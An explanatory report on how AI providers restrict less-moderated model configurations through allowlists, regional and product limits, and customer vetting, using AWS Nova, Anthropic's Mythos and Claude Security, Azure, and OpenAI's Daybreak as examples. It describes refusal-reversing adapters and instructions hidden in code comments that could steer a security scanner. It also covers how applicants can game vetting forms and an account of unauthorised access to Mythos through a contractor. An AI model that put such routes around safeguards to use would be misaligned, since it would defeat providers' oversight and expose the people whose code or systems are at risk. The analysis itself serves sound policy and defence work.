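# Allowlists and Regional Limits in the Staged Rollout of Less-Moderated AI Models

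## What a less-moderated configuration is and what a staged rollout does

A company's security team wants to train staff to spot phishing emails, which trick readers into giving up passwords. The team asks an AI provider's standard model to write a sample, and the model refuses.

Criminals send the same request. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it had blocked hackers who were trying to get Claude to write tailored phishing emails (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, 2025). The two requests can be worded identically and differ only in sender and purpose, which the model cannot observe directly.

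For the security team this is a false refusal, because the model has turned down a legitimate request. Some providers respond by offering a less-moderated configuration, a version or setting of the model that refuses or blocks less than the standard offering. It would help the criminal as well as the trainer, so providers often keep it from the general public. They limit it to approved customers on an allowlist, to certain regions, or to one way of calling the model. Some then use a staged rollout, widening access in steps with a decision at each step.

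A simpler remedy would be to let the team explain itself in the prompt, but Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found that this can backfire. They examined 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models refused or watered down 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 21.8% when students said they were authorised and 11.6% when they didn't. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when the task looked risky, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claim. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone can still type "I am authorised", and a model that accepted this claim would be very easy to fool. An allowlist moves the check from the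 conversation to the account, where the provider can ask for documents.

### The layers of moderation

Moderation happens in several places, and it helps to work outward from the model itself.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. A provider that wants a model that refuses less generally has to train one. OpenAI did this with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which it describes in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) as trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and not intended to be significantly more skilled.

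Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that label requests or outputs and can block them. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter for its Gemini models scores each response on how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, in four categories such as harassment and dangerous content. The customer sets the level at which blocking starts, and a blocked response comes back empty. These filters do not directly influence the model's behavior, so a customer who switches them off gets whatever the model writes, which may still be a refusal. The adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. "Less-moderated" is therefore always relative to one provider's standard offering, and one company may offer everybody what another reserves for approved customers.

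Users can easily confuse the two layers. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published software flaw. With the default GPT‑5.5, either an automated check flags the chat, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. The user doesn't get the exploit either way, but the provider would have to change a different part of the system in each case to allow the request.

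Account-level monitoring examines an account's requests together. Ten harmless-looking questions can add up to an attack, and a classifier that judges each one alone may miss it. Anthropic cites attacks that span many requests as one reason it retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. The provider can respond to what monitoring finds by narrowing or ending the account's access.

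Non-configurable controls are safeguards that stay on for every customer and that no approval removes. A classifier, a trained refusal or an account rule can each serve as one. Google's cover child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. In mid-2026, Anthropic's application form let approved customers get blocks on exploiting software flaws adjusted, but not those on ransomware development. Under the later rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals a less-moderated configuration, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything the company's biology safeguards stop remain off limits to every participant.

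A less-moderated configuration changes trained refusals, classifiers or both. It does not change the non-configurable controls, and monitoring often gets tighter. OpenAI pairs its most permissive model with stronger verification and account-level controls, and Anthropic requires data retention by default for customers who join its programme. Customers give up some privacy and do some paperwork in exchange for fewer refusals, though Anthropic warns that approved users will still meet some blocks on work the programme allows.

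### Three limits that combine

Providers restrict these configurations by customer, region, and inference product. The customer limit is an allowlist of who may use the configuration. The region limit can depend on where the servers are, where the user is, or where the customer is legally based, and these can be different places. The inference product limit determines how the customer may call the model, since providers sell model calls on demand, through a custom deployment, or inside a finished application.

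A request has to pass every limit that applies. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes an offer with all three limits. Amazon's cloud business provides relaxed moderation on two of its Nova models only to approved customers, in its Northern Virginia region, through one deployment method. A German hospital that has to keep its data in Europe could be approved and still be unable to use the relaxed settings. The number of customers on an allowlist can therefore overstate how many can use the less-moderated configuration.

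A product limit can serve another purpose, such as monitoring. Anthropic says it restricts its verification programme on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers rent models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Providers rarely explain product limits this plainly.

### The rollout as a loop

In a staged rollout, the provider gives a group access to the configuration, observes how the group uses it, and decides what to do next. The provider can widen access, hold the group at its present size, change the safeguards, or withdraw the configuration. Unless it withdraws the configuration, it continues to observe and then decides again.

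The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice for makers of the most advanced models, describes a version of this loop. One of its example safety measures is limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually based on monitoring. Signatories also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they cannot conclude that its risks are acceptable.

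A provider can withdraw a model by closing accounts only if no one else has a copy of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by running the model on its own servers, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

A provider can learn about misuse from a staged rollout only if it can see how customers use the model. AWS's *Responsible use* states that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the model's answers. If that also applies to approved use of the Nova settings, a customer could misuse them and AWS would have no transcript to read.

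Early users also have to resemble later users if providers are to learn from them how the model will be used more widely. An allowlist makes this less likely because providers choose early customers who seem unlikely to misuse the model. A few months without incident among vetted security firms therefore provide little evidence of what unvetted users would do with the same configuration. They provide better evidence about false refusals, because legitimate users are the ones who encounter them.

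Finally, the decision to broaden access has to depend on what the provider observed. Solaiman describes staged release as running over a predetermined amount of time, with the intervals used for work such as watching for malicious actors and researching harms. If the schedule continues regardless of what that work finds, it only delays the release. OpenAI comes closer to basing the decision on evidence when it describes learning from a smaller set of partners under monitoring and feedback. Yet it says it will broaden access as identity checks, rules on approved use and misuse monitoring improve. These are sensible things to wait for, but they are OpenAI's own controls, and the company could improve them all without learning how often people misuse the model.

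### Other reasons for the same limits

A provider may have no interest in learning about misuse and still arrive at an allowlist, a region limit and a product limit.

Legal restrictions can determine who is on an allowlist. Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 model in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. Those organisations were on the list because of export controls.

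Limited server capacity is another reason to stage a rollout, and one announcement can include some limits set for capacity and others set for safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added the model to subscription plans in stages because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. In the same post, it restricted Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted partners because of the risk of misuse. Someone who saw only the two access lists could easily have assumed that both were safety measures.

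A rollout can start small because a team has to switch a new setting on somewhere first, and one region and one product is a natural place to begin. Earlier agreements about data can also limit who gets access. For now, Anthropic opens its verification programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data retention rules.

Publicity and sales are harder to document as motives, since companies are unlikely to give them as their reason. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier restricted model. It also argued that selective access lets both companies make money from their models' hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals. Limiting access in this way also advertises the product, even if nobody intended it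 to.

Another safety motive for a staged rollout is to give defenders a head start, a motive that doesn't depend on the provider learning anything from usage logs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a defender and an attacker. Under a public release both get the newest model at once, whereas under a restricted pre-release only the defender gets it. The attacker stays one generation behind, and the defender can begin shipping fixes before the attacker is ready.

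Readers of public documentation often have to guess among these. AWS gives no reason for any of its three limits and refers interested customers to their account manager. Google marks one filter setting as restricted, also without giving a reason. The European code does require companies to justify going ahead with a model, but they send that justification to the Commission's AI Office, and it need not explain why one setting is available only in Virginia. The best clue, though weaker than a stated reason, is often what happened just before a limit changed. A limit lifted when a government approves was probably a legal one, and a limit lifted when new servers arrive was probably about capacity.

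### Structured access and the gradient of release

The idea of controlling use by controlling access goes back to a debate about what AI researchers should publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate had started from the wrong question, because a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. He thought withholding part of the information was a poor way to govern the tool, since no partial release would let users do only good things with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to give offensive replies. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so it was unusable until users found a substitute for that code online, which then gave them full use of the model.

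The alternative is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let people use it without giving them a copy. The developer can then vet users, offer different tiers of access to different kinds of user, cap the number of requests, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT‑3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, partly for commercial reasons. He did not count OpenAI's earlier staged release of GPT‑2 as an example, since users received copies they could modify.

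Solaiman placed ways of releasing a model on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers can also gate access at several of these levels, admitting some people and not others. Approved users can get around gating by sharing passwords or screens, but Solaiman still considered it a useful barrier. She worried, however, that it leaves the critical decisions with the company that owns the model.

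The scale sorts systems by how much of them outsiders can access. It doesn't measure how much a system refuses, which is where much of the recent change has occurred. Providers now limit who can use a model with fewer safeguards, as well as who can use a model at all. The public can therefore use a guarded version while an approved group uses the same model with some safeguards removed.

The theory of staged rollout has also changed. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a system available from giving people the resources and usability they need to benefit from it, which approval alone does not do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) treats the allowlist as a way to favour good users rather than filter out bad ones. It proposes "differential access", under which developers promote weaker cyber capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to all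 but a few defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would make every use of the most capable systems traceable to an accountable party, and sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

Less has changed about who decides on access. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists deployment decisions as unsettled, because a model's downstream effects are so hard to foresee. In practice, companies mostly decide for themselves, although by October 2026 Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing every application for Anthropic's most permissive cybersecurity tier.

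## How a less-moderated configuration is built and tied to one inference product

The less-moderated settings for Nova, Amazon's own family of models, are a good example because AWS has published both instructions for customers and an account of the engineering. AWS trains the core model to refuse some requests and uses a classifier, which it calls the output model, to check each response before the customer receives it. A less-moderated configuration has to change both, since either one could still block an answer.

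### What a customer can ask for

AWS sorts the adjustable moderation into four areas:

- **Safety** covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- **Sensitive content** includes profanity, nudity and bullying.
- **Fairness** covers bias and culture.
- **Security** covers malware and malicious content.

AWS offers three relaxed configurations: security alone, the other three areas together, or all four. Four independent switches would allow fifteen. The security team that wanted a sample phishing email could choose security alone. A media company that wants summaries of film scripts full of swearing has to accept a model that also refuses less about weapons, drugs and bias, because profanity can't be relaxed separately. AWS doesn't explain why it groups the areas this way. A guess, based on how the settings work, is that each configuration probably needs its own training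 and testing, which would make three much cheaper to offer than fifteen.

The non-configurable controls stay on in all three combinations. AWS names two, preventing harm to children and preserving privacy, but introduces them with "such as", so there may be more. AWS's general guidelines for Nova also cover animal abuse and some kinds of misinformation. Neither topic appears in the descriptions of the four areas or among the named controls, so a customer can't tell from the documentation whether approval would affect either topic.

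### From application to response

An adapter, a small set of extra numbers, changes how the core model responds without altering its original weights. *Teaching models to forget*, an AWS post by Hu and two colleagues, calls this approach "unlearning". Broadly, Amazon trains the adapter to reverse the model's refusals in chosen areas, and customers receive it already trained.

An approved request then passes through these steps:

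1. The customer contacts its AWS account manager, or opens a support case, and discusses which areas to relax. AWS accepts only "approved business use cases" and doesn't list what qualifies.
2. AWS shares the adapter with the customer's account, using a tool for sharing resources between accounts.
3. The customer accepts the adapter and copies it. The copy appears in Bedrock as a custom model with its own identifier.
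4. The customer deploys this custom model for on-demand inference, which means paying for each use instead of reserving computing capacity. The deployment has to be in Northern Virginia, and it gets an identifier of its own.
5. The customer's software sends a prompt and gives the deployment's identifier where it would normally name a standard model. No other code has to change.
6. The core model responds with the adapter applied. The output model checks the response under settings that match the customer's approved areas, and AWS returns whatever passes.

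A filter may still stop some of an approved customer's prompts before they reach the less restricted core model. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), AWS's service card on the uses and limits of a newer Nova model, describes filters on prompts as well as responses, but AWS mentions matching only the output moderation to a customer's approval.

### What Amazon measured

AWS's *Teaching models to forget* compares the standard Nova 2 Lite with a customised version. Each percentage below is the share of prompts that the model refused. Red-team prompts are ones that testers write to provoke harmful output.

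| Prompts | Standard model | Customised model | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.51% | 32.77% | 53.74 |
| Security | 91.61% | 45.73% | 45.88 |
| Sensitive content | 79.02% | 33.58% | 45.44 |
| Fairness | 51.84% | 23.83% | 28.01 |
| Red-team prompts | 98.10% | 47% | 51.10 |

The adapter reduced the model's abilities only slightly. The model's score fell from 94.12% to 92.57% on following instructions, from 86.40% to 85.20% on mathematics, and from 74.80% to 73% on writing code.

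Approved customers can still expect many refusals, since the customised model refused nearly half of the security prompts. The adapter may have only partly reversed the training, or some prompts may have been blocked by the non-configurable controls. AWS doesn't separate these causes.

These figures also don't measure false refusals. AWS treats a high refusal rate on sensitive content as a sign that legitimate requests are being blocked, but many refusals of red-team prompts were presumably correct. To measure false refusals, Amazon would have to separate the prompts a legitimate customer might send from those the model should refuse, then report results for each group.

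A refusal rate also does not measure harm. According to the service card, the standard Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to 95.8% of about 1,400 prompts that tried to draw out biased answers, far more than the 51.84% of fairness prompts it refused in the adapter tests. The two sets of prompts may differ, but a model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by giving a balanced answer. AWS reports no safe-response rate for the customised model, so its figures measure how much more often the model answers, but not how many of the extra answers are harmful.

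### Do the figures show that other areas stay unchanged?

AWS also claims that the customised model "behaves identically to the base Nova model for non-configured policy areas". This matters for an allowlist because a provider that approves a company for security work needs to know that it hasn't also given the company a model more willing to discuss weapons.

The published figures don't test the claim that an adapter relaxes only the areas it targets. AWS reports on one customised model, whose refusals fell in every category, but doesn't state which areas its adapter was meant to relax. If the adapter covered all four, there is no untouched area to compare. If it covered fewer, refusals also fell where they should have stayed the same, and the claim is wrong. A proper test would relax security alone and then measure refusals in the other three areas. It would also include prompts about child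 safety and privacy, where no adapter should change anything.

There is some reason to doubt that behaviour would be identical. AWS warns in the service card that customising a model can affect its safety and fairness. It says only that its own method "minimizes" such changes, and it tells customers to test the result. The warning appears in a passage about customers training Nova on their own data, but an adapter that reverses refusals also changes the model's behaviour and directly targets its safeguards.

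The output model reduces this worry because it is separate from the adapter. If AWS keeps it strict in the areas a customer has no approval for, it can catch harmful responses that the core model no longer refuses to write. The system as a whole could then still limit less-moderated output to approved areas. The results can't settle this either, because AWS doesn't state whether the output model was running during the tests.

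### Which models and regions the settings cover

Amazon tested Nova 2 Lite, but its documentation offers the settings only for the earlier Nova Lite and Nova Pro, which also makes these results harder for customers to rely on. The documented models and region haven't changed since AWS's launch notice of 21 October 2025, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*. Amazon may already supply a Nova 2 Lite adapter on request, since the engineering post offers ready-made adapters for "Amazon Nova" without naming a version, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

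AWS doesn't explain its limits, but two of them, the region and the inference product, could have ordinary technical reasons. AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* lists two US regions, but Oregon serves only a model from Meta, so customers can deploy custom Nova models on demand only in Northern Virginia, whether or not they have relaxed the model's moderation. In a separate post on customising Nova, AWS says that adapter-based models run through on-demand inference, while models with all their weights retrained use reserved capacity.

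So a team that built the settings as an adapter would have ended up with this product in this region even if nobody had thought about misuse. AWS may also have had a safety motive, but the limits are weak evidence of one.

The configuration also depends on its base model remaining available. In July 2026, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* relayed a report that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models. It did not name Lite or Pro, and neither is on the lists of retired or soon-to-retire models in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. If AWS did begin to retire them, new customers could no longer start using them, so an allowlist can close to newcomers for reasons unrelated to misuse. Existing customers could keep their deployments for a while, though they might lose access after 15 days without use.

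### What the separate deployment achieves

Because the less-moderated version of Nova is a custom deployment with its own identifier, a company can run it alongside the standard version and choose between them for each task. Administrators can use AWS's access controls to decide which staff and software may call the less-moderated version. A program gets relaxed moderation only if someone has written that identifier into it. If AWS relaxed moderation for the whole account instead, every application the company runs on Nova would change at once, including any chatbot that talks to the public.

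Because every request includes the deployment's identifier, the company can also log, count and examine its less-moderated traffic separately. AWS provides tools that record activity and usage, and customers can keep prompts and responses in their own storage. These records mostly help the customer's auditors. AWS doesn't keep these prompts and responses, and its abuse detection on Bedrock is automated.

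The configuration can be switched off in one place, its deployment. Deleting the deployment stops requests to it and leaves standard Nova running. The custom model remains in the customer's account, however, so the customer can deploy it again.

How AWS would end a customer's access is less clear. AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* explains how the owner of a custom model can withdraw a share, but it doesn't cover copies, and the customer has already copied an adapter by the time it is in use. AWS still has much more control than a company whose weights have leaked, because every request runs on AWS's servers. It could presumably disable the copy, close the account, or return the output model to its standard settings for that identifier.

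A customer might also pass the adapter on. By default, a custom model works only in the account and region where it was created, but AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* describes how the owner can share one with another account in the same organisation. AWS doesn't say whether approved customers can share a moderation adapter this way. If they can, a subsidiary that AWS never approved might obtain a core model that refuses less. The new copy would probably have a different identifier, though, and AWS would have no reason to relax the output model for it.

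### Adapters, filter settings and finished applications

Google's adjustable filters, described in the previous section, are a simpler design because every customer calls the same model. The provider doesn't have to train an adapter, and it can change a customer's setting without deploying another model. But AWS attributes Nova's unwanted refusals to training, which a filter setting doesn't change, so this design would have done little for the team that wanted a phishing email. And because all customers call the model by the same name, the provider or customer has to record the setting with each request to identify less-moderated traffic later.

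An adapter affects the trained refusals, but its side effects are harder to predict. It also needs more upkeep, because the provider will probably have to train and test a new one for each new base model. Amazon appears to train each adapter once and give copies to many customers, so "an adapter per customer" mostly describes who holds the copies. If so, a mistake in one adapter would affect every customer who uses that combination.

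Users of a finished application cannot write open-ended prompts. The provider runs a permissive model in the background, and the application takes a particular kind of input and returns a particular kind of output. Because users can ask for so little, the provider can admit people it has barely checked, whereas AWS checks who the customer is and then lets it write any prompt. The application also does only the jobs its designers planned for, so the security team could not get a phishing email out of a code scanner, whatever approval it had.

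### Claude Security and the case for returning only outputs

Claude Security searches a company's code for security flaws and suggests patches. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security's scans would run on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners two months earlier. Any customer on the Enterprise plan can use the scanner. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, these customers don't need approval from the Cyber Verification Program.

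The user chooses a code repository, Mythos scans it, and the user gets a list of findings. When the user moves on to fixing a flaw, the work passes to an ordinary model that the organisation already has permission to use. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Security*, attributes the scans to "a Claude Mythos model" without giving a version number.

Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. If users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, Anthropic considers the risk "much lower". It is extending this approach to other companies' security products, which would run Mythos behind their own interfaces.

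Some press coverage described this arrangement inaccurately. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, wrote that Mythos would reject a user's request to carry out an attack. Such a rejection would come from a trained refusal or a classifier, and a clever prompt can sometimes get past either. Anthropic instead relies on the user having nowhere to make the request. Mboizi also wrote that Mythos is available in the Claude Security plugin, which runs inside a customer's own coding tool and uses whatever models the account already has. Anthropic limits Mythos scans to its hosted application.

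The argument is convincing for open-ended misuse. A criminal can't simply ask the scanner to write ransomware, choose a victim, or work through a failed attack step by step. The argument is less convincing for knowledge of security flaws, because the scanner is designed to produce that knowledge.

### What patches and findings can give away

When Anthropic announced the change in August, it listed a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix for each finding. The help page now also lists the files and lines involved, and a field called "How the attack works", which explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Another field gives the exploit scenario, the conditions it needs and the damage it would do. These details need not include working attack code, but a skilled attacker or another model with weaker safeguards could use them as a starting point.

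The scanner also does some of the hardest work, which is checking whether the bugs it finds are real. Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, told Mboizi's readers that an AI-assisted scan had found bugs with surprisingly little effort, and that most of the effort went into "telling the real bugs from the ones that just looked real". Claude Security verifies each finding in several stages before showing it, so an attacker who obtained the results would be spared that work, just as the defender is.

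A patch reveals less than a full finding, but it shows where the flaw is and gives a strong hint about what was wrong. This matters little while the patch stays inside one company. Once the patch is public, or the same code turns up in other products, anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. Flaws can go unfixed long after they are found. In a guide to securing code with its models, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities found by scanning open-source software and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%. A company with its own engineers may well fix its code faster.

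Much therefore depends on whose code people scan. Anthropic's terms allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan, which excludes outside open-source projects. The help page doesn't describe a technical check that enforces this. Customers connect repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, by giving Anthropic's app access to them. For other hosts, they enter an address and a token that can read the code. Both steps show that the customer can read the code, but someone who stole it could read it too. Someone could also copy a public project into a private repository and scan it there. They would still need an Enterprise account, and they would risk leaving evidence because Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention for the scanner. Both deter misuse, but less so when an attacker has taken over a genuine customer's account.

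Users also have some influence over what Mythos reads. They can edit the project's threat model, which describes how the software is deployed and which risks matter, and add design documents. The scanner uses these to decide what to flag and how to rate it. The code can also contain comments in plain English. A malicious user could hide instructions in any of these, perhaps asking for more detail about an attack, and the answer could appear in the several parts of a finding that are free prose. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of how well the scanner resists this. Anthropic's claim that users have no direct access to Mythos still holds, but they can try to steer it indirectly. Anthropic could make this harder by replacing the prose with fixed categories, but developers would then lose the explanations they need to judge whether a finding is real.

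Even without a malicious user, findings can reach people who can't see the code. When the owner of a project leaves the company, the new owner can read its findings, including those for repositories they can't open on GitHub. Customers can also send findings automatically to other systems, such as the workplace chat service Slack, and someone could then steal a list of unfixed flaws from those systems too.

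The products that Anthropic's partners build will also differ in how much they leak. A tool that returns only a patch gives away less than one that explains the attack, even if both use the same model. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but the scanner's scope includes findings that explain attacks on the customer's own code.

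## How customers are approved, and how approval goes wrong

Microsoft publishes more than AWS about who qualifies for approval, so its cloud service, Azure, is a clearer example of how a provider decides who may turn safeguards off.

Azure's filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Every customer can choose how severe content has to be before a filter blocks it, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by its account teams or belong to an "eligible program", and both groups have to meet additional requirements. Microsoft doesn't name the programmes or specify the requirements in its access rules.

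The same customers can apply, on a separate form, to change Azure's abuse monitoring. Microsoft warns that it may set stricter criteria for turning monitoring off on some advanced models. Reviewing the two applications separately makes sense because a customer with both approvals would face fewer blocks and less oversight.

### What a check can test

A provider can check who the applicant is, what business the two already do together, and what the applicant wants the configuration for.

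An identity check confirms that the organisation exists and that the applicant works there, which gives the provider someone to hold responsible later. A commercial relationship adds a contract, a payment history and, on Azure, Microsoft staff who know the customer. A customer with this relationship has more to lose from misuse, but its payment history is no evidence of how it plans to use an unfiltered model.

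The stated use is the only part of an application that directly concerns the customer's purpose, and it is the easiest part to make up. Under the older terms in Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could use the service only for purposes they had selected on a registration form, and Microsoft could require them to verify the information again.

All of this describes the applicant on the day it applies. Six months later, the security lead who filled in the form may have left, and the replacement may never have seen the conditions. The company may also have found new uses for the model without telling the provider.

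Many customers also build products for other people. A charity that runs an advice chatbot could pass every check, and then anyone on the internet could send prompts to the model through the chatbot, even though the provider has vetted only the charity.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 customers apply for a less-moderated configuration and 10 of them are malicious. The provider's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 20% of the honest ones. These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between stopping malicious applicants and approving honest ones.

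Nine of the ten malicious applicants and 198 of the 990 honest ones fail. That leaves 793 approved customers, 792 honest and one malicious, so the malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.13% of approved customers.

That is roughly an eightfold improvement, but 22 honest applicants are refused for each malicious one stopped. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage one malicious customer could do, which the percentages don't measure. More than one could also get in. If each of the ten malicious applicants has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is about a 65% chance that at least one does.

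The same result comes from working with odds. Before the check, the odds that an applicant is malicious are 10 to 990. Multiplying them by the malicious pass rate divided by the honest pass rate, which is 0.1 divided by 0.8, gives odds of 1 to 792. Only the ratio between the two pass rates changes the mix of customers, so a provider that rejects both groups at the same high rate ends up with a smaller allowlist but the same proportion of malicious customers as the applicant pool.

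Malicious applicants can push the check in that direction by learning the criteria. The table keeps the rejection rate for honest applicants at 20% and lowers the share of malicious applicants the check stops.

| Malicious applicants stopped | Malicious customers admitted | Honest customers admitted | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 792 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 5 | 792 | 0.63% |
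| 20% | 8 | 792 | 1.00% |
| 10% | 9 | 792 | 1.12% |

By the third row, the provider has turned away 198 honest customers and the malicious share is back at its starting level. In the last row, malicious applicants pass more often than honest ones, which could happen if they study the form carefully while honest applicants hurry through it.

Applicants can learn from being turned down. In January 2025, a user of Microsoft's support forum asked for help after an unsuccessful application to remove Azure's filters (nonplasmic, 2025, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*). A volunteer moderator suggested applying again with more detail about the intended use and compliance measures. This advice is sensible, but it would help dishonest applicants as much as honest ones.

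Microsoft's account-team rule is much harder to get around this way, because a criminal group that reads the public criterion still doesn't have an account team. A small honest company may not have one either. Criteria that are hard to fake usually take money, time or size to meet, so a provider could end up with an allowlist full of large companies without meaning to favour them.

### Legitimate customers who can't qualify

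Several customers have described this problem on Microsoft's forum. Their posts give mostly the customer's side, and they aren't evidence of how common the problem is, because people whose applications succeed have little reason to post.

Bell (2026) wrote in *Azure OpenAI API* that his startup had set Azure's filters to block only high-risk content, but a prompt still failed. He found nothing in it that looked high-risk and cut everything that anyone might misread, but it failed again. Because the startup works with sensitive material, he expected more false refusals and applied to have the filters modified. Microsoft rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status at the time.

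If that was the whole reason, Bell's planned use of the model played no part in the decision, and describing his work better wouldn't have improved his chances. He said the company had spent a year building its product and was starting to see promising interest from customers.

In an earlier case, a non-profit was building chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Garcia Munoz (2024) explained in *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* that early trials had triggered the filters, one of which covers sexual content. He had read that only managed customers could apply for full control of the filters and that nobody could become a managed customer. A Microsoft moderator confirmed both points and suggested adjusting the thresholds, which may have been enough, and adding a blocklist, which would have blocked more content rather than less.

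Advice has been inconsistent. In *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (2025), a Microsoft moderator told another applicant in June 2025 to contact the sales team to become a managed customer. Eleven months later, Bell found that route closed. Microsoft may have been accepting new managed customers in June 2025, or the moderator may have been wrong.

A customer that Azure rejects can sometimes switch to another provider, such as Google, whose adjustable filters are off by default on recent models. This makes rejection less harmful to honest customers, but malicious applicants can switch too, so strict vetting at one company does little to prevent misuse that another company's standard model would allow.

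### Providers as gatekeepers

Being turned away matters much more when only one or two companies sell what the customer needs, which is why complaints about gatekeeping are strongest in cybersecurity. Axios argued that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. It suggested watching whether approved companies begin to build products that others can't match. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, so some of the companies asking it for access may be its competitors.

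The first allowlists partly support the complaint. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its first restricted cyber model, in April 2026, it gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. There is a good safety argument for starting with them, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects many people. But smaller security firms had to wait while some of the world's richest companies got a head start. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

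Providers have responded partly by funding help for customers. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support under Daybreak, its programme for approved cyber defenders. It gave priority to water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks, non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Daybreak already had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI also arranged for more than 35 partner products and services to include its cyber models, which could reach organisations too small to run a model themselves.

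Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the subsidy as credit that customers can spend only on OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI wants them to use the credit within six months. A small water utility still needs someone who can act on what the model finds, which is presumably why OpenAI included training. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timeline, so OpenAI still chooses which organisations get the cheaper access.

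Approving a whole class of customers by rule leaves OpenAI much less room to pick favourites. About a week after the subsidy, it announced that it would approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue, the programme's less sensitive tier, at half price. A county office, for example, then has to prove only that it is a government body. Government bodies still have to request the more permissive tier separately and pay the standard price for it. A similar rule for private companies would be harder to write, since anyone can register a company and call it a security firm.

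Opening tiers to individuals also helps, because researchers without a large employer can then apply. OpenAI, for example, vets individual security researchers as well as organisations. This means more work and some risk for the provider, because an individual has no compliance department and may have less of a track record to check.

Faster review helps qualified applicants who are waiting. It would not have helped Bell, who reported his refusal three days after his first post. Hurried reviewers may also stop fewer malicious applicants, which would worsen the figures in the worked example.

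### Stolen and shared access

So far the malicious customer has had to apply. Someone who can use another person's access doesn't have to.

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg first reported this, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly kept using Mythos since, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

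If this account is right, better vetting of the 40 companies would not have stopped the group, because it got access through Anthropic's own supplier. An allowlist of customers doesn't cover the contractors and employees who can also access the model.

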